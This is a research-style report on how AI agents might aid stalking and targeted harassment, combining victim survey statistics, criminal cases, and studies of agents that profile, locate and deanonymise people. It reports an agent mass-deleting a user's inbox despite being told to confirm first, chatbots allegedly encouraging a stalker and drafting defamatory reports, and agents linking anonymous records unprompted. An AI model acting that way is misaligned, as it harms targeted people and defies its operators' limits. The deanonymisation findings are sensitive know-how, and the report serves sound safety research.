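# AI Agents in Stalking and Targeted Harassment: What They Add and What Can Limit Them

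## What are stalking and targeted harassment, and what could an AI agent change?

Stalking is repeated unwanted contact, watching or following that frightens or seriously distresses the victim, or would do so to a reasonable person. Unlike with most crimes, no single act has to be an offence. The offence is the pattern of acts aimed at one person, which the law calls a "course of conduct". AI agents are programs in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps. They are relevant to stalking because they can look things up, keep notes, act on a schedule and send messages, all of which stalkers already do by hand.

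The US National Institute of Justice's *Overview of Stalking* (2007) counts conduct as stalking only if it occurs on at least two occasions and would make a reasonable person afraid. Government statisticians use a slightly broader definition in a survey bulletin that the US Justice Department's Office on Violence Against Women (2022) sent to Congress. They count the same behaviour twice, or two different behaviours once each, and they accept substantial emotional distress as well as fear. Of the twelve behaviours they list, six are physical, such as following someone, waiting outside a workplace or pressing friends for the person's whereabouts. The other six use technology and range from unwanted calls to tracking devices.

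Targeted harassment means repeated hostile acts aimed at one identified person, with or without physical pursuit. It may involve one pursuer (anyone who stalks or harasses) or many. It overlaps heavily with stalking, but each can happen without the other. For example, a stalker may send only declarations of love, and a crowd may harass someone none of them has ever followed.

Cyberstalking is stalking by electronic means, though the United States has no uniform definition of it. The bulletin's definition excludes phone calls, voice messages and texts, because its survey could not separate texts from calls. In 2019, about 2.7 million US residents experienced stalking with technology of any kind, and about 0.9 million experienced cyberstalking under this narrower definition. Doxing is publishing someone's private or identifying details, such as a home address, without consent.

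### Why the harm lies in the pattern

In an invented case, Dana has told a former colleague, Rob, that she does not want to hear from him. On Monday he emails to ask how her new job is going. On Thursday flowers arrive at her new office, though she never told him where it was. The next week he leaves a friendly comment under her running club's photographs, and on Saturday he is standing near the finish line of the club's race.

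People often email old colleagues, send flowers and watch races. But Dana now knows that Rob ignores her refusal, can find out where she works, and may turn up wherever she goes. The race frightens her because of the three events before it.

Nobody else is well placed to see the pattern, because the email company handled only an email and the florist only an order. An AI model would be in much the same position if Rob asked it to find an office address or word a friendly note, since the request would contain one harmless-looking act and none of the history. Some acts are serious on their own. A threat to kill can be a crime, and a single doxing post can do lasting damage because strangers act on it afterwards. Still, a safeguard that treats each act separately will tend to miss stalking, whether a person or a program applies it.

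### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces text in response to what a person types, and nothing more happens until the person does something with that text. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly perceives its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the result, until it reaches its goal or exhausts its budget.

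Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, runs the loop. Suppose the operator (the person who sets an agent running) asks for a plumber who can come on Friday. The model first outputs a short plan and a request for a web search. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model may then output a request to open one plumber's booking page and, if that page shows no free slots, a request to try another. The model still only produces text, but the scaffolding acts on some of it without waiting for a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists memory, web browsers and a computer interface among agents' usual tools.

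The line between a chatbot and an agent is partly a convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used products. It included only products that do most of their work without supervision, make at least three tool calls from a high-level instruction, change things in their environment as well as converse, and handle vague or unfamiliar tasks. It also found that most of the 30 do not by default tell third parties that they are AI, so someone who receives a message from an agent may think a person wrote it.

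The added capabilities that matter most for stalking are memory, running on a schedule and sending messages. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has all three. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to take the initiative without a prompt, and as most useful when it has full access to its owner's inbox, browser and chat apps. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat migration*, after a standard setup the agent runs a check every 30 minutes by default, and each scheduled job has private notes that the agent can read and update during a run.

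Mainstream products offer more restricted versions. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes recurring tasks and monitoring for changes. The trade site CMOtech US reports that these tasks can search the web and remember previous runs, run at most once an hour, and may pause if the user is inactive. ChatGPT's agent mode can also act inside accounts the user has signed it into, though OpenAI has it ask for confirmation before high-impact actions and refuse some tasks.

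An agent with memory and a schedule has persistence, meaning it can continue, repeat or resume a task over days or weeks without new instructions. However, *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that an agent can act on a malicious instruction only if it has a tool for the act, such as one that sends email. An agent that can only search might find Dana's office, but Rob would still have to write to her himself.

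### Advising a pursuer and acting for one

Much of the public evidence on AI and stalking concerns chatbots that gave advice or wrote text. The best documented case is Brett Dadig, a Pennsylvania podcaster. When the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania announced the charges, it said he had relied on a chatbot's advice in trying to meet women at gyms (*Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats*, 2025). 404 Media identified the chatbot as ChatGPT (*ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*). Dadig pleaded guilty in March 2026, and WPXI reported his prison sentence in October (*Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026). The chatbot may have encouraged him to carry on, which is serious, but Dadig himself went to the homes and workplaces and made the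 calls and posts.

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), an anonymous woman suing OpenAI alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce false clinical-style reports about her, then spread them among her family, colleagues and clients. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, ChatGPT drafted the reports, but the man distributed them himself.

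One alleged case falls in between. In *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*, 404 Media reported the arrest of a Massachusetts man accused of building a chatbot in the likeness of a professor he had stalked for seven years. Strangers who asked the bot where she lived could get her real address and an invitation to come over. The bot could do this without planning or using any tools beyond conversation, and it could continue while the man was doing something else.

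Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. Cases like Dadig's are therefore evidence about encouragement, planning and drafting. We can learn very little from them about whether a pursuit would continue if the pursuer lost interest, fell ill or went on holiday, because Dadig carried out the pursuit himself and it would have stopped when he did.

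### What "force multiplier" would have to mean

Warnings about AI misuse often call AI a "force multiplier", a military term for something that lets the same troops achieve more. That claim is hard to dispute or check without a specific result and a baseline. One testable version is that, given the same hours of effort, a stalker with an agent finds a victim's new address sooner, or keeps up contact for more weeks, than a comparable stalker with only a phone and a search engine. Researchers could test parts of this with consenting volunteers standing in for victims.

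A person can already harass someone at high volume without an AI agent. KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026) reports on Percy Bryant, who, according to prosecutors, called his victim about 600 times in one week. That is roughly 86 calls a day, which one person with a phone and enough time can manage. The number of messages is also a poor measure of harm. Six thousand calls would probably not be ten times as bad as six hundred, since the victim's week was ruined well before the last call. An agent that found her new number after she changed it would add far more harm, even with a single call.

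An agent might help a pursuer in at least five ways, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Speed is the simplest gain and means that the same work takes less time. Skill means that the pursuer can do something they couldn't do before. The two are easy to confuse. In the ChatGPT lawsuit, the woman's lawyers argue that the man could not otherwise have produced such documents at that "volume and speed", but they also stress how authoritative the documents seemed. The gain was speed if he could have written equally convincing reports in a month, and skill if he could never have written them.

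Agents differ most clearly from chatbots in how long they can keep going. Some unwanted pursuit after a break-up ends because the pursuer calms down or gets bored. But an agent set to run a check every half hour will still be making 48 checks a day in the tenth week unless someone or something stops it.

A pursuer with an AI agent might also target more victims at once. A partial precedent comes from computer crime. Krebs on Security reports Amazon's finding that an apparently low-skilled hacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. Amazon's CJ Moses attributed this to efficiency and scale rather than deeper skill, and noted that the hacker moved on to easier targets whenever the defences were good. The comparison applies poorly to someone like Rob, who wants Dana and would not switch to an easier target. It applies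 better to Dadig, who had 11 victims in several states.

The last and most speculative possible gain is distance from the act. A person who gives the task to an agent need not write the threat or hear the victim's voice, and might do things through the agent that they would be reluctant to do in person. They might also be able to say, sometimes truthfully, that they never asked for a particular message. Agents do stray from instructions. For example, a director of AI safety at Meta told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it mass-delete her inbox.

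These gains could raise the total harm by two routes. More people could become pursuers, or each pursuer could do more. In symbols, if N is the number of pursuers, v the average number of victims each has, and h the average harm to each victim, then

total harm = N × v × h.

The first route raises N and the second raises v or h. Because the terms multiply, modest increases compound. If there were 10 per cent more pursuers and each did 50 per cent more harm, the total would rise by 65 per cent. Skill and distance seem most likely to raise N, by drawing in people who lacked the know-how or the nerve. Stamina mostly raises h, and speed could raise either.

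The routes call for different evidence. A survey of victims estimates roughly N × v, so it can't distinguish one pursuer with four victims from four pursuers with one each. Case files give v and h, but only for the people who get caught. The remedies may also differ, because a little added difficulty might deter someone who would pursue only if it were easy, but would probably do much less to deter a man prepared to dial 600 times.

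### Who can step in

Suppose Rob had given part of his campaign to an agent. As its operator, he could stop it at any time, but that would not protect Dana from him. The provider, the company that offers the model or agent, could have it decline his requests or could close his account. The woman suing OpenAI alleges that this safeguard failed when the company's human reviewers restored the man's account the day after the company deactivated it. There may also be no provider able to monitor the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, outside any monitored environment.

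Dana's address might have come from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal records. The broker could delete the address or refuse to sell it. The platform is the service that delivers Rob's messages to her, such as an email host or a social network. It can block him even if it doesn't know that software wrote the messages.

Police and courts can consider the emails, the flowers and the race together, and they can order Rob to stay away or send him to prison. But they usually depend on the victim to report the pattern, and fewer than a third of US stalking victims went to the police in 2019, according to the Office on Violence Against Women. Protection orders also don't stop everyone. Two of Dadig's victims obtained them, and he violated the orders online and in person, according to *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's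 Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026). When gyms banned him and people reported him to the police in one city, he moved on to another.

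## How do stalkers and harassers find and pursue their victims?

Stalkers mostly pursue people they already know, mainly by calling, messaging and turning up in person. Many never have to search for the victim. A former husband usually knows his ex-wife's address, at least until she moves, though Rob had to find out where Dana's new office was. Information about where someone lives or works therefore matters most when the pursuer is a stranger or the victim has moved or changed workplaces.

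### What victims report

The most detailed figures come from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey for 2019, which is also the source of the twelve behaviours mentioned earlier. The Bureau estimated that there were 3.4 million victims, or 1.3 per cent of the population aged 16 and over, according to a bulletin from the Office on Violence Against Women. Between July and December 2019, Census Bureau interviewers asked about 105,000 people aged 16 and over about stalking in the previous 12 months. They asked by phone or in person, at the end of a longer interview about crime. The response rate was 51.9 per cent, counting refusals at every stage, but the statisticians found little sign that non-response biased the results.

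The 2019 round of the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Victimization Survey (SVS)* appears to be the most recent, following rounds in 2006 and 2016. The survey's page still listed 2019 as the latest data at the end of 2025. The best American baseline therefore predates chatbots and agents.

The bulletin gives each behaviour as a percentage of the victims of that kind of stalking, physical or technological. The last column below shows all twelve behaviours as percentages of the full 3.4 million victims, so the two kinds can be compared.

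| Behaviour | Kind | Victims | Share of victims of that kind | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted calls, voice messages or texts | Technology | 1,802,160 | 65.8% | 53% |
| Unwanted emails or online messages | Technology | 1,493,980 | 54.6% | 44% |
| Following or watching | Physical | 1,344,250 | 58.4% | 39% |
| Showing up at or passing by places | Physical | 1,122,720 | 48.8% | 33% |
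| Pressing friends or family for information | Physical | 955,470 | 41.5% | 28% |
| Monitoring through social media | Technology | 873,850 | 31.9% | 26% |
| Posting, or threatening to post, personal or unwanted material | Technology | 802,040 | 29.3% | 23% |
| Waiting at home, work, school or elsewhere | Physical | 718,100 | 31.2% | 21% |
| Spying with devices or software | Technology | 610,180 | 22.3% | 18% |
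| Leaving or sending unwanted items | Physical | 507,800 | 22.1% | 15% |
| Tracking with an electronic device or app | Technology | 394,000 | 14.4% | 12% |
| Sneaking into a home, car or other place | Physical | 391,880 | 17.0% | 11% |

Most victims experienced more than one of these. Nearly half (47 per cent) reported both physical and technological stalking, a third only technological and a fifth only physical. Those who experienced both were the most frightened, with 67 per cent fearing they would be killed or physically harmed, compared with 30 per cent of those stalked only through technology.

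The table contains little about how stalkers find their victims. Of the behaviours listed, only pressing friends and family is plainly a way of locating someone. Monitoring social media and tracking devices can also reveal where a person is, but the interviewers did not ask how the stalker first got an address or phone number, and many victims would not have known. The survey therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of stalkers bought a record or ran a search.

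About 67 per cent of victims knew their stalker. The stalker was a current or former partner (mostly former) for 25 per cent of all victims, another relative for 5 per cent, and a friend, neighbour, colleague or other acquaintance for 38 per cent. Another 18 per cent said the stalker was a stranger, and 14 per cent could not say who it was. Among people stalked only through technology, 26 per cent could not say. Some of these unidentified stalkers may have been former partners, so the true share of victims who knew their stalker could be higher.

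### Why the surveys disagree

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, reports much higher numbers than the Bureau. According to VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, a summary of the CDC's 2016/2017 survey, stalkers targeted about 8.6 million women and 4.8 million men in the preceding 12 months. That total is about three and a half times the Bureau's 2016 figure of 3.8 million people, even though it leaves out 16- and 17-year-olds.

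The setting of the questions probably explains some of this. CDC respondents start with questions about their health, while the Bureau's have just completed an interview about crime, and victims often don't think of stalking as a crime. *Online and Offline Stalking Victimisation in the Crime Survey* (Janickyj, Tanczer and Blom, 2026) found that, among 4,577 people in England and Wales who had been pestered or harassed, the most common view was that what happened was wrong but not a crime.

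The CDC's estimates of stalking depend heavily on how it conducts its survey. In 2016/2017, 31.2 per cent of women and 16.1 per cent of men reported ever having been stalked. In the 2023/2024 round, according to VAWnet's 2025 summary, the figures were 22.5 and 9.7 per cent. A lifetime rate cannot fall that fast, because someone who was stalked in 2010 still counts as a victim in 2024. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Smith, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that between the two rounds the agency replaced telephone interviews with a web questionnaire, drew its sample from addresses instead of phone numbers and reworded the stalking questions. Those changes are a much likelier explanation for the lower figures than a real decline in stalking.

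The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated in October 2026 that 3.9 per cent of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, about 1.9 million, had experienced stalking in the year to March 2026. That is three times the American rate for 2019. But people in England and Wales answer the stalking questions privately, in a self-completion section, and the two surveys word the questions differently, so the gap is weak evidence of which country has more stalkers.

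The newest ONS figures cannot show that more people are stalking, or that AI is helping them, because they record a single year's increase and the ONS changed its questionnaire at the start of that survey year. The previous estimate was 1.4 million victims, 70 per cent of them women, according to the Alton Herald's *Fewer stalking and harassment offences recorded in Hampshire*. The ONS does not describe the change from that estimate as a rise in stalking. It did find a statistically significant rise in repeated harassment, from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent of people, and in a November 2026 release it reported a significant rise in stalking by partners and relatives. However, it thinks the new questionnaire probably affected the size of the increase in domestic abuse.

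The longest trend comes from Janickyj and colleagues, who used answers from 147,711 people surveyed in England and Wales between 2012 and 2020 and found that cyberstalking grew faster than physical stalking. They defined cyberstalking narrowly, as repeated obscene or threatening emails or social network messages, or repeated posting of personal, obscene or threatening information, that caused fear, alarm or distress. They put texts, letters and phone calls in a separate category, "cyber-enabled stalking", which was more common but declined over the period. A stalker who switched from threatening texts to threatening social network messages would therefore add to the growth in cyberstalking and the decline in cyber-enabled stalking. Neither category includes location tracking.

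By contrast, the Bureau found that the number of Americans stalked only through technology fell from 1.3 million in 2016 to 1.1 million in 2019. That category includes calls and texts, so the two trends don't contradict each other. Academic estimates of cyberstalking vary even more. A review in *Adolescent Cyberviolence in South Korea* found lifetime rates from 6.5 to 46 per cent, a range that is wide partly because some researchers count only victims who were afraid.

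In data from England and Wales, the stalker was a partner or relative for 69 per cent of victims of threatening texts, letters and calls, but for 32 per cent of victims of cyberstalking in the narrow sense. A plausible reason is that strangers usually don't have the victim's phone number, while anyone can write to a public account.

### What a partner already has

A partner or former partner already has almost everything that a stranger would have to look for. The stalker in these cases is more often a man, and he knows the woman's full name, her address, when she leaves for work and where the children go to school. He may also know her passwords, pay for her phone contract or still share a tablet with her. He can ring her sister and her friends, and if she moves, one of them may tell him where, perhaps without realising that they shouldn't.

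*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) examines how abusers use these advantages. It draws on focus groups in New York City with 39 survivors of partner abuse and interviews with 50 professionals who work with survivors. Many of the attacks were technically simple, with the abuser signing in to a phone or account as an ordinary user or installing a ready-made app. The researchers call this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary", someone who does only what the normal user interface permits. These attacks worked because the abuser owned the device, had set up the account, knew the password, or could force the victim to reveal it. Most security features are designed to stop outsiders, so they give little protection against someone who lives with the victim.

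People who don't know how to monitor a partner can get help from others online. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) examined five forums where people discussed monitoring a partner, three of them devoted to infidelity. When members asked how to do it, others recommended products and offered help, though some urged them to stop. A companion study, *So-called Privacy Breeds Evil* (Bellini, Tseng and colleagues, 2021), found that people commonly presented the surveillance as a justified response to suspected cheating. *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues, 2018) found that most apps that could be used to spy on a partner were "dual-use" products, sold for legitimate purposes such as keeping track of children or finding a lost phone.

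These studies are good evidence of how partner surveillance works but weak evidence of how common it is, because they rely on people who sought help or chose to post. The same is true of *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019), for which Havron, Freed and colleagues checked the devices and accounts of 44 survivors. They found possible spyware, compromised accounts or risky settings for about half. In the Bureau's much broader sample, 18 per cent of stalking victims reported being spied on with devices or software and 12 per cent reported being tracked electronically, while calls and messages were far more common.

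Former partners also tend to pursue their victims differently. Studies collected in *Characteristics and Consequences of Intimate and Non-Intimate Partner Stalking in Lithuania* found that they were more likely than other stalkers to threaten to kill, to turn up where they could meet the victim and to approach people around her, and that they kept going for longer. A stranger doing the same would first have to find out who the victim is, then where she lives or works, and then who her friends are. Each step involves searching for information, buying it or lying to get it, and any of these attempts can fail.

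### When someone else does the finding

In doxing, the person who finds the information often leaves the pursuit to others. For *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (2017), Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues built a classifier to detect doxes, which are files of someone's personal details. They ran it on more than 1.7 million text files posted over about 13 weeks on three sites where people often share doxes. About 0.3 per cent of the files, or roughly 5,000, were doxes.

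The researchers then labelled 464 of the doxes by hand. About nine in ten included some form of address, about six in ten a phone number, and about half some information on the victim's family. Passwords and financial details were much rarer. Doxers who stated a motive most often cited justice or revenge. They usually thought the victim deserved it, for example for cheating someone or for belonging to a group they disliked.

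Most of the victims in the sample were male, whereas the Bureau found that women were more than twice as likely as men to be stalked. Part of the difference may come from the sites, which drew many of their users from gaming and hacking circles. But the difference also suggests that public doxing and stalking by a former partner are largely separate problems with different victims. A former partner who already knows the victim's address gains little by publishing it, unless he wants strangers to join in the harassment.

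Some people dox without being committed enemies of their victims. Chen, Cheung and Chan surveyed 2,120 secondary school students in Hong Kong for *Doxing: What Adolescents Look For and Their Intentions* (2019), and about one in ten admitted to having done it. They more often looked for social information, such as who was seeing whom, than for details that would identify or locate a person. Boys were more likely than girls to look for the latter. A study of schoolchildren in one city can't be generalised very far, but it shows that doxing takes no special training.

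### From a record to a front door

In a few well-documented cases, bought or public information led a killer to the victim. Liam Youens had been obsessed with Amy Boyer, a 20-year-old in New Hampshire, since their school days, though she hardly knew him. In 1999 he placed a series of orders with Docusearch, an online information broker, which sold him her Social Security number and later, for $109, her workplace address. According to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *Remsburg v. Docusearch*, a subcontractor got the address from Boyer herself rather than from a database, by phoning her and lying about who was calling and why. About five weeks after receiving the address, Youens drove there, shot Boyer as she left work and then killed himself.

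Esther Salas is a federal judge in New Jersey. In July 2020 Roy Den Hollander, a lawyer who had brought a case before her, came to her home disguised as a delivery driver. He killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. Salas has said that he had compiled a dossier on her family, including her address, her routes to work, her best friend's name and her church. She stressed that this was legal. Records can contain some of this information, but he also seems to have watched her neighbourhood. The killing led to federal and state laws on judges' addresses.

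Early on 14 June 2025, a man dressed as a police officer shot Minnesota State Senator John Hoffman and his wife, Yvette, who both survived. He then killed State Representative Melissa Hortman and her husband, Mark, at their home. Prosecutors charged Vance Boelter with stalking as well as murder. The FBI's affidavit described notebooks containing the names of more than 45 officials and a list of 11 people-search sites, which sell personal records to the public by name. The list suggests that he used these sites to look for addresses, but it does not prove that any of them provided one. Candidates' home addresses also often appear in election filings and on campaign websites.

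None of these men had lived with his victim, and each needed an address he didn't have. The cases show that a determined near-stranger can get one with modest effort and that this can be fatal, but they can't show how often it happens. They are famous because they ended in murder, and nobody has counted the people who bought a similar record and did nothing with it, or who wanted it for a harmless reason such as finding a lost cousin. It is also unclear what these men would have done without the records. Youens might have given up, or he might have followed Boyer from her home.

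### Sixty-three victims by hand

One person can target many victims without AI. Matthew Hardy, from Northwich in north-west England, began targeting his schoolmates in 2009, while still at school, and is believed to have affected 63 people over the next 11 years. He made fake social media profiles to befriend them, sometimes posed as their friends or relatives, and in some cases spread rumours about them. In 2011 he admitted breaking into a former schoolmate's Facebook account and impersonating her.

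Hardy's 63 victims in 11 years average about one new victim every two months. That is not a high rate, but he did not necessarily leave earlier victims alone when he found a new one, and someone has to keep up a false profile's story and answer replies. Hardy did this mainly with social media accounts and a great deal of time. If a future stalker uses an agent and has dozens of victims, the number alone will not prove that the agent made it possible.

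Hardy was also extremely unusual. For 58 per cent of victims in the Bureau's survey, the unwanted behaviour occurred between two and ten times in total. Only 7 per cent counted more than 50 occurrences, and another 11 per cent said there had been too many to count.

### What has held pursuers back

Lack of access is the obstacle to pursuers with the best evidence behind it. Several independent groups of survivors and professionals have described pursuers using a shared home, account or phone plan. Pursuers who lacked an address spent money and effort to get one. The difference between texts and social media messages in England and Wales also fits this pattern. But all of this evidence is observational, and no researcher has compared otherwise similar stalkers who could and could not obtain an address, so the size of the effect is unknown. Many victims do try to limit access. In the Bureau's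 survey, 27 per cent had changed personal information, such as a phone number, to protect themselves, and 63 per cent had blocked calls or messages.

Studies of partner surveillance agree that a lack of skill appears to hold former partners back very little, and pursuers can learn what they don't know from others on the forums. There is less evidence about strangers. Youens did not need to be a good investigator because he could pay one, but someone trying to find out who runs an anonymous account may have nobody to pay. Some would-be pursuers presumably fail at this point, but there is no estimate of how many because surveys of victims miss them.

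Time must limit the most active stalkers, since nobody can watch a house and answer messages under six false names around the clock. But there are no good measurements of how many hours stalkers spend. The closest is a finding by Mohandie and colleagues, repeated in a fact sheet from MyFLFamilies, the site of Florida's child and family agency, that two-thirds of stalkers pursue their victims at least once a week. Their sample came largely from police, prosecutors and corporate security departments, so it probably overrepresents serious cases. Most victims reported ten incidents or fewer, and their stalkers can hardly have been short of time, since ten emails can be written in an afternoon. Saving labour would matter more to someone like Hardy, or to a person who would have sent a hundred messages if each had taken no effort.

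Fatigue is harder to judge, because pursuit can end for many reasons. About 18 per cent of victims in the Bureau's survey said the stalking had lasted less than a month, 44 per cent between a month and a year, and 24 per cent two years or more. Some of it was presumably still going on at the time of the interview. *When Do Repeated Intrusions Become Stalking?* (Purcell, Pathé and Mullen, 2004) found that, in an Australian community sample, harassment that continued beyond two weeks was likely to go on for much longer, while a large group of cases had ended before then. So there is fairly good evidence that many pursuits end early, but it is only a guess that the pursuers got tired or bored. Some will have been blocked, been warned off by a friend or met someone else.

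The last restraint is fear of being caught, and the evidence on it is mixed. Police arrested Hardy ten times. Courts gave him suspended sentences and restraining orders in 2011 and 2013, but he continued until a 2020 arrest led to a nine-year prison sentence, later cut to eight. Mohandie and colleagues found that almost a third of stalkers had stalked before. In *The Tactical Topography of Stalking Victimization and Management* (2002), Spitzberg pooled 103 studies and found that stalkers violated restraining orders in about 40 per cent of cases on average. Most orders therefore had no known violation, though some of those stalkers would have stopped anyway.

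The risk of being caught is also fairly low. Most American victims don't go to the police, and in 2019 a third of those who didn't thought the police couldn't do anything. England and Wales have well over a million victims a year, but courts there issued 232 Stalking Protection Orders between February and December 2021 (ONS, 2024). Even a low risk of being caught may deter many people who have jobs and reputations to lose. Victim surveys and case files can't show how many, because anyone deterred from starting wouldn't appear in them.

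## How well can agents find and identify a particular person?

An AI agent can help a pursuer who lacks an address if it can find the address or a location close to it. Researchers have tested this ability in several ways. Some give an agent a name and count the correct facts it returns. Some test deanonymisation, in which the agent gets an anonymous account, or an interview with the names removed, and has to identify the person. Others show a model a photograph and measure how close its guess is to the correct location.

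This research began with simpler tasks. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text. In 2024, Kim and colleagues studied how models with web access could gather basic personal details, such as email addresses. Most later studies date from 2026, but several tested models from 2024 or 2025, so current models may well do better.

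### Starting from a name

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, compared chatbots, an agent they had built and human searchers. They randomly picked 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference and got their consent by email. Each search started with only the person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university. The human searchers, three PhD students in computer science, did the same task by hand. Annotators then checked the facts from all the searches.

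| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Wrong facts per person | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | 8 | 71% | 2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o with web search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 1 | 5 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 | 5 |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 7 | 21 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 21 | 14 |
| PhD students | 15 | 100% | 0 | 18 |

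The wrong-facts column is calculated from the two columns before it. Without web access, GPT-4o offered about four facts per person and none were correct, so the models had not simply memorised facts about these people.

Chen and colleagues summarise their result as more than 90 per cent accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. No single run in the table clearly matches all three figures. The $3 figure comes from the Gemini 2.5 Pro run, which took about 21 minutes. The GPT-4o agent was fast and accurate but refused in 30 per cent of cases.

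The agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro found about six times as many facts as the three students in roughly the same time. It also matched a correct photograph to 83 per cent of the targets, compared with 40 per cent for the students. But the students were not professional investigators, and they probably skipped trivial facts because they had to write each one down.

Many of the facts the agent reported would also be of little use to a stalker. The most common kinds were accomplishments, such as papers and prizes, and links to online profiles. When the researchers asked 60 other people to rate the sensitivity of different kinds of information, accomplishments scored 3.1 out of 7 and location 6.9. About 87 per cent of the agent's location facts were correct, averaged across models, but that category combines current whereabouts, home addresses and past addresses, so we can't tell from this figure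 how often the agent found where somebody lives.

In a second study, 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations let the agent profile them and then checked the results. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92 per cent of them correct. The same model had scored only 79 per cent on the academics, so the volunteers may have been more lenient than the annotators. One volunteer had posted about cafés and restaurants in two cities. The volunteer confirmed that the agent had correctly worked out their weekly routine and the location of the family home from the pattern of those posts, though no single post had revealed them.

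Journalists at Futurism tested more directly whether AI can find home addresses. They gave Grok, a chatbot rather than an agent, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok immediately returned a current home address for ten of them, an outdated one for seven and a work address for four. In about a dozen cases it returned somebody else's details. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, points out that Grok's answers cited a data broker as the source of some of the home addresses. In those cases the chatbot helped users find a record faster, but the record was already on sale.

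### Linking scattered clues to one person

A pursuer may have only a few clues about someone, such as a hobby, a job title and a rough location. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents combine clues that identify nobody on their own. They first repeated a well-known privacy attack from the 2000s, in which researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to people. The agent received a few of one person's film ratings, with small errors added, and had to pick that person's record out of 1,000. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded in 79 per cent of cases, Claude 4.5 in 53 per cent, and the specialised method from the original attack in 56 to 60 per cent. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

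The researchers then tested whether the wording of the request matters. They created 60 pairs of small tables about invented people. Exactly one person appeared in both tables of a pair, under a name or customer number in one and anonymously in the other. The agent received one of three requests: an ordinary business question that needed both tables, a request for anyone who appeared in both, or a request for the anonymous record of a named target.

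| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis: correct links | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both: correct links | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find anyone in both: refusals | 0 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Find a named target: correct links | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| Find a named target: refusals | 6 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Claude 4.5 linked the records in about three quarters of cases where nobody had asked it to identify anyone. When the request named a target, o4-mini and Claude 4.5 both succeeded more often, though o4-mini also refused more often.

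Naming the target left GPT-5's average success rate at 85 per cent because two changes cancelled out. Its success rose to 95 per cent when the clues included personal traits or habits, but fell from 90 to 65 per cent when they consisted only of places and times. The fall was mostly due to GPT-5 refusing five of 20 requests, when it had refused none without the name. Ko and colleagues suspect that linking a name to places and times looks like tracking, which safety training teaches the model to decline.

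Five refusals are weak evidence, and Claude 4.5 moved in the opposite direction. The targets were also invented, often identified only by a customer number, and models may respond differently to a request about a real woman. Still, stalkers nearly always have a particular person in mind, and in this test naming a specific target rarely stopped the agent.

Agents succeeded less often with real data. With ethics approval, the team took 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006, choosing those with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent using Gemini named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. It identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names masked.

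### Naming the person behind an account

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with web access on 338 accounts from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The owners had publicly linked these accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers and exposed nobody who was trying to stay anonymous. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent to identify each owner. It identified 226 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others.

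Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers say the agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. They did not publish the agent, to limit misuse. Other parts of the study used models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2.

They also tested the reverse task, which is closer to that of a stalker who knows the victim's name and wants to find the account where she speaks freely. For this they used automated matching instead of an agent browsing the web. Given a LinkedIn profile and 1,000 possible Hacker News accounts, the system found the right account for 68 per cent of people, at a setting where nine in ten of its answers were correct. With 89,000 possible accounts it found 55 per cent, and the researchers extrapolate to about 45 per cent for a million.

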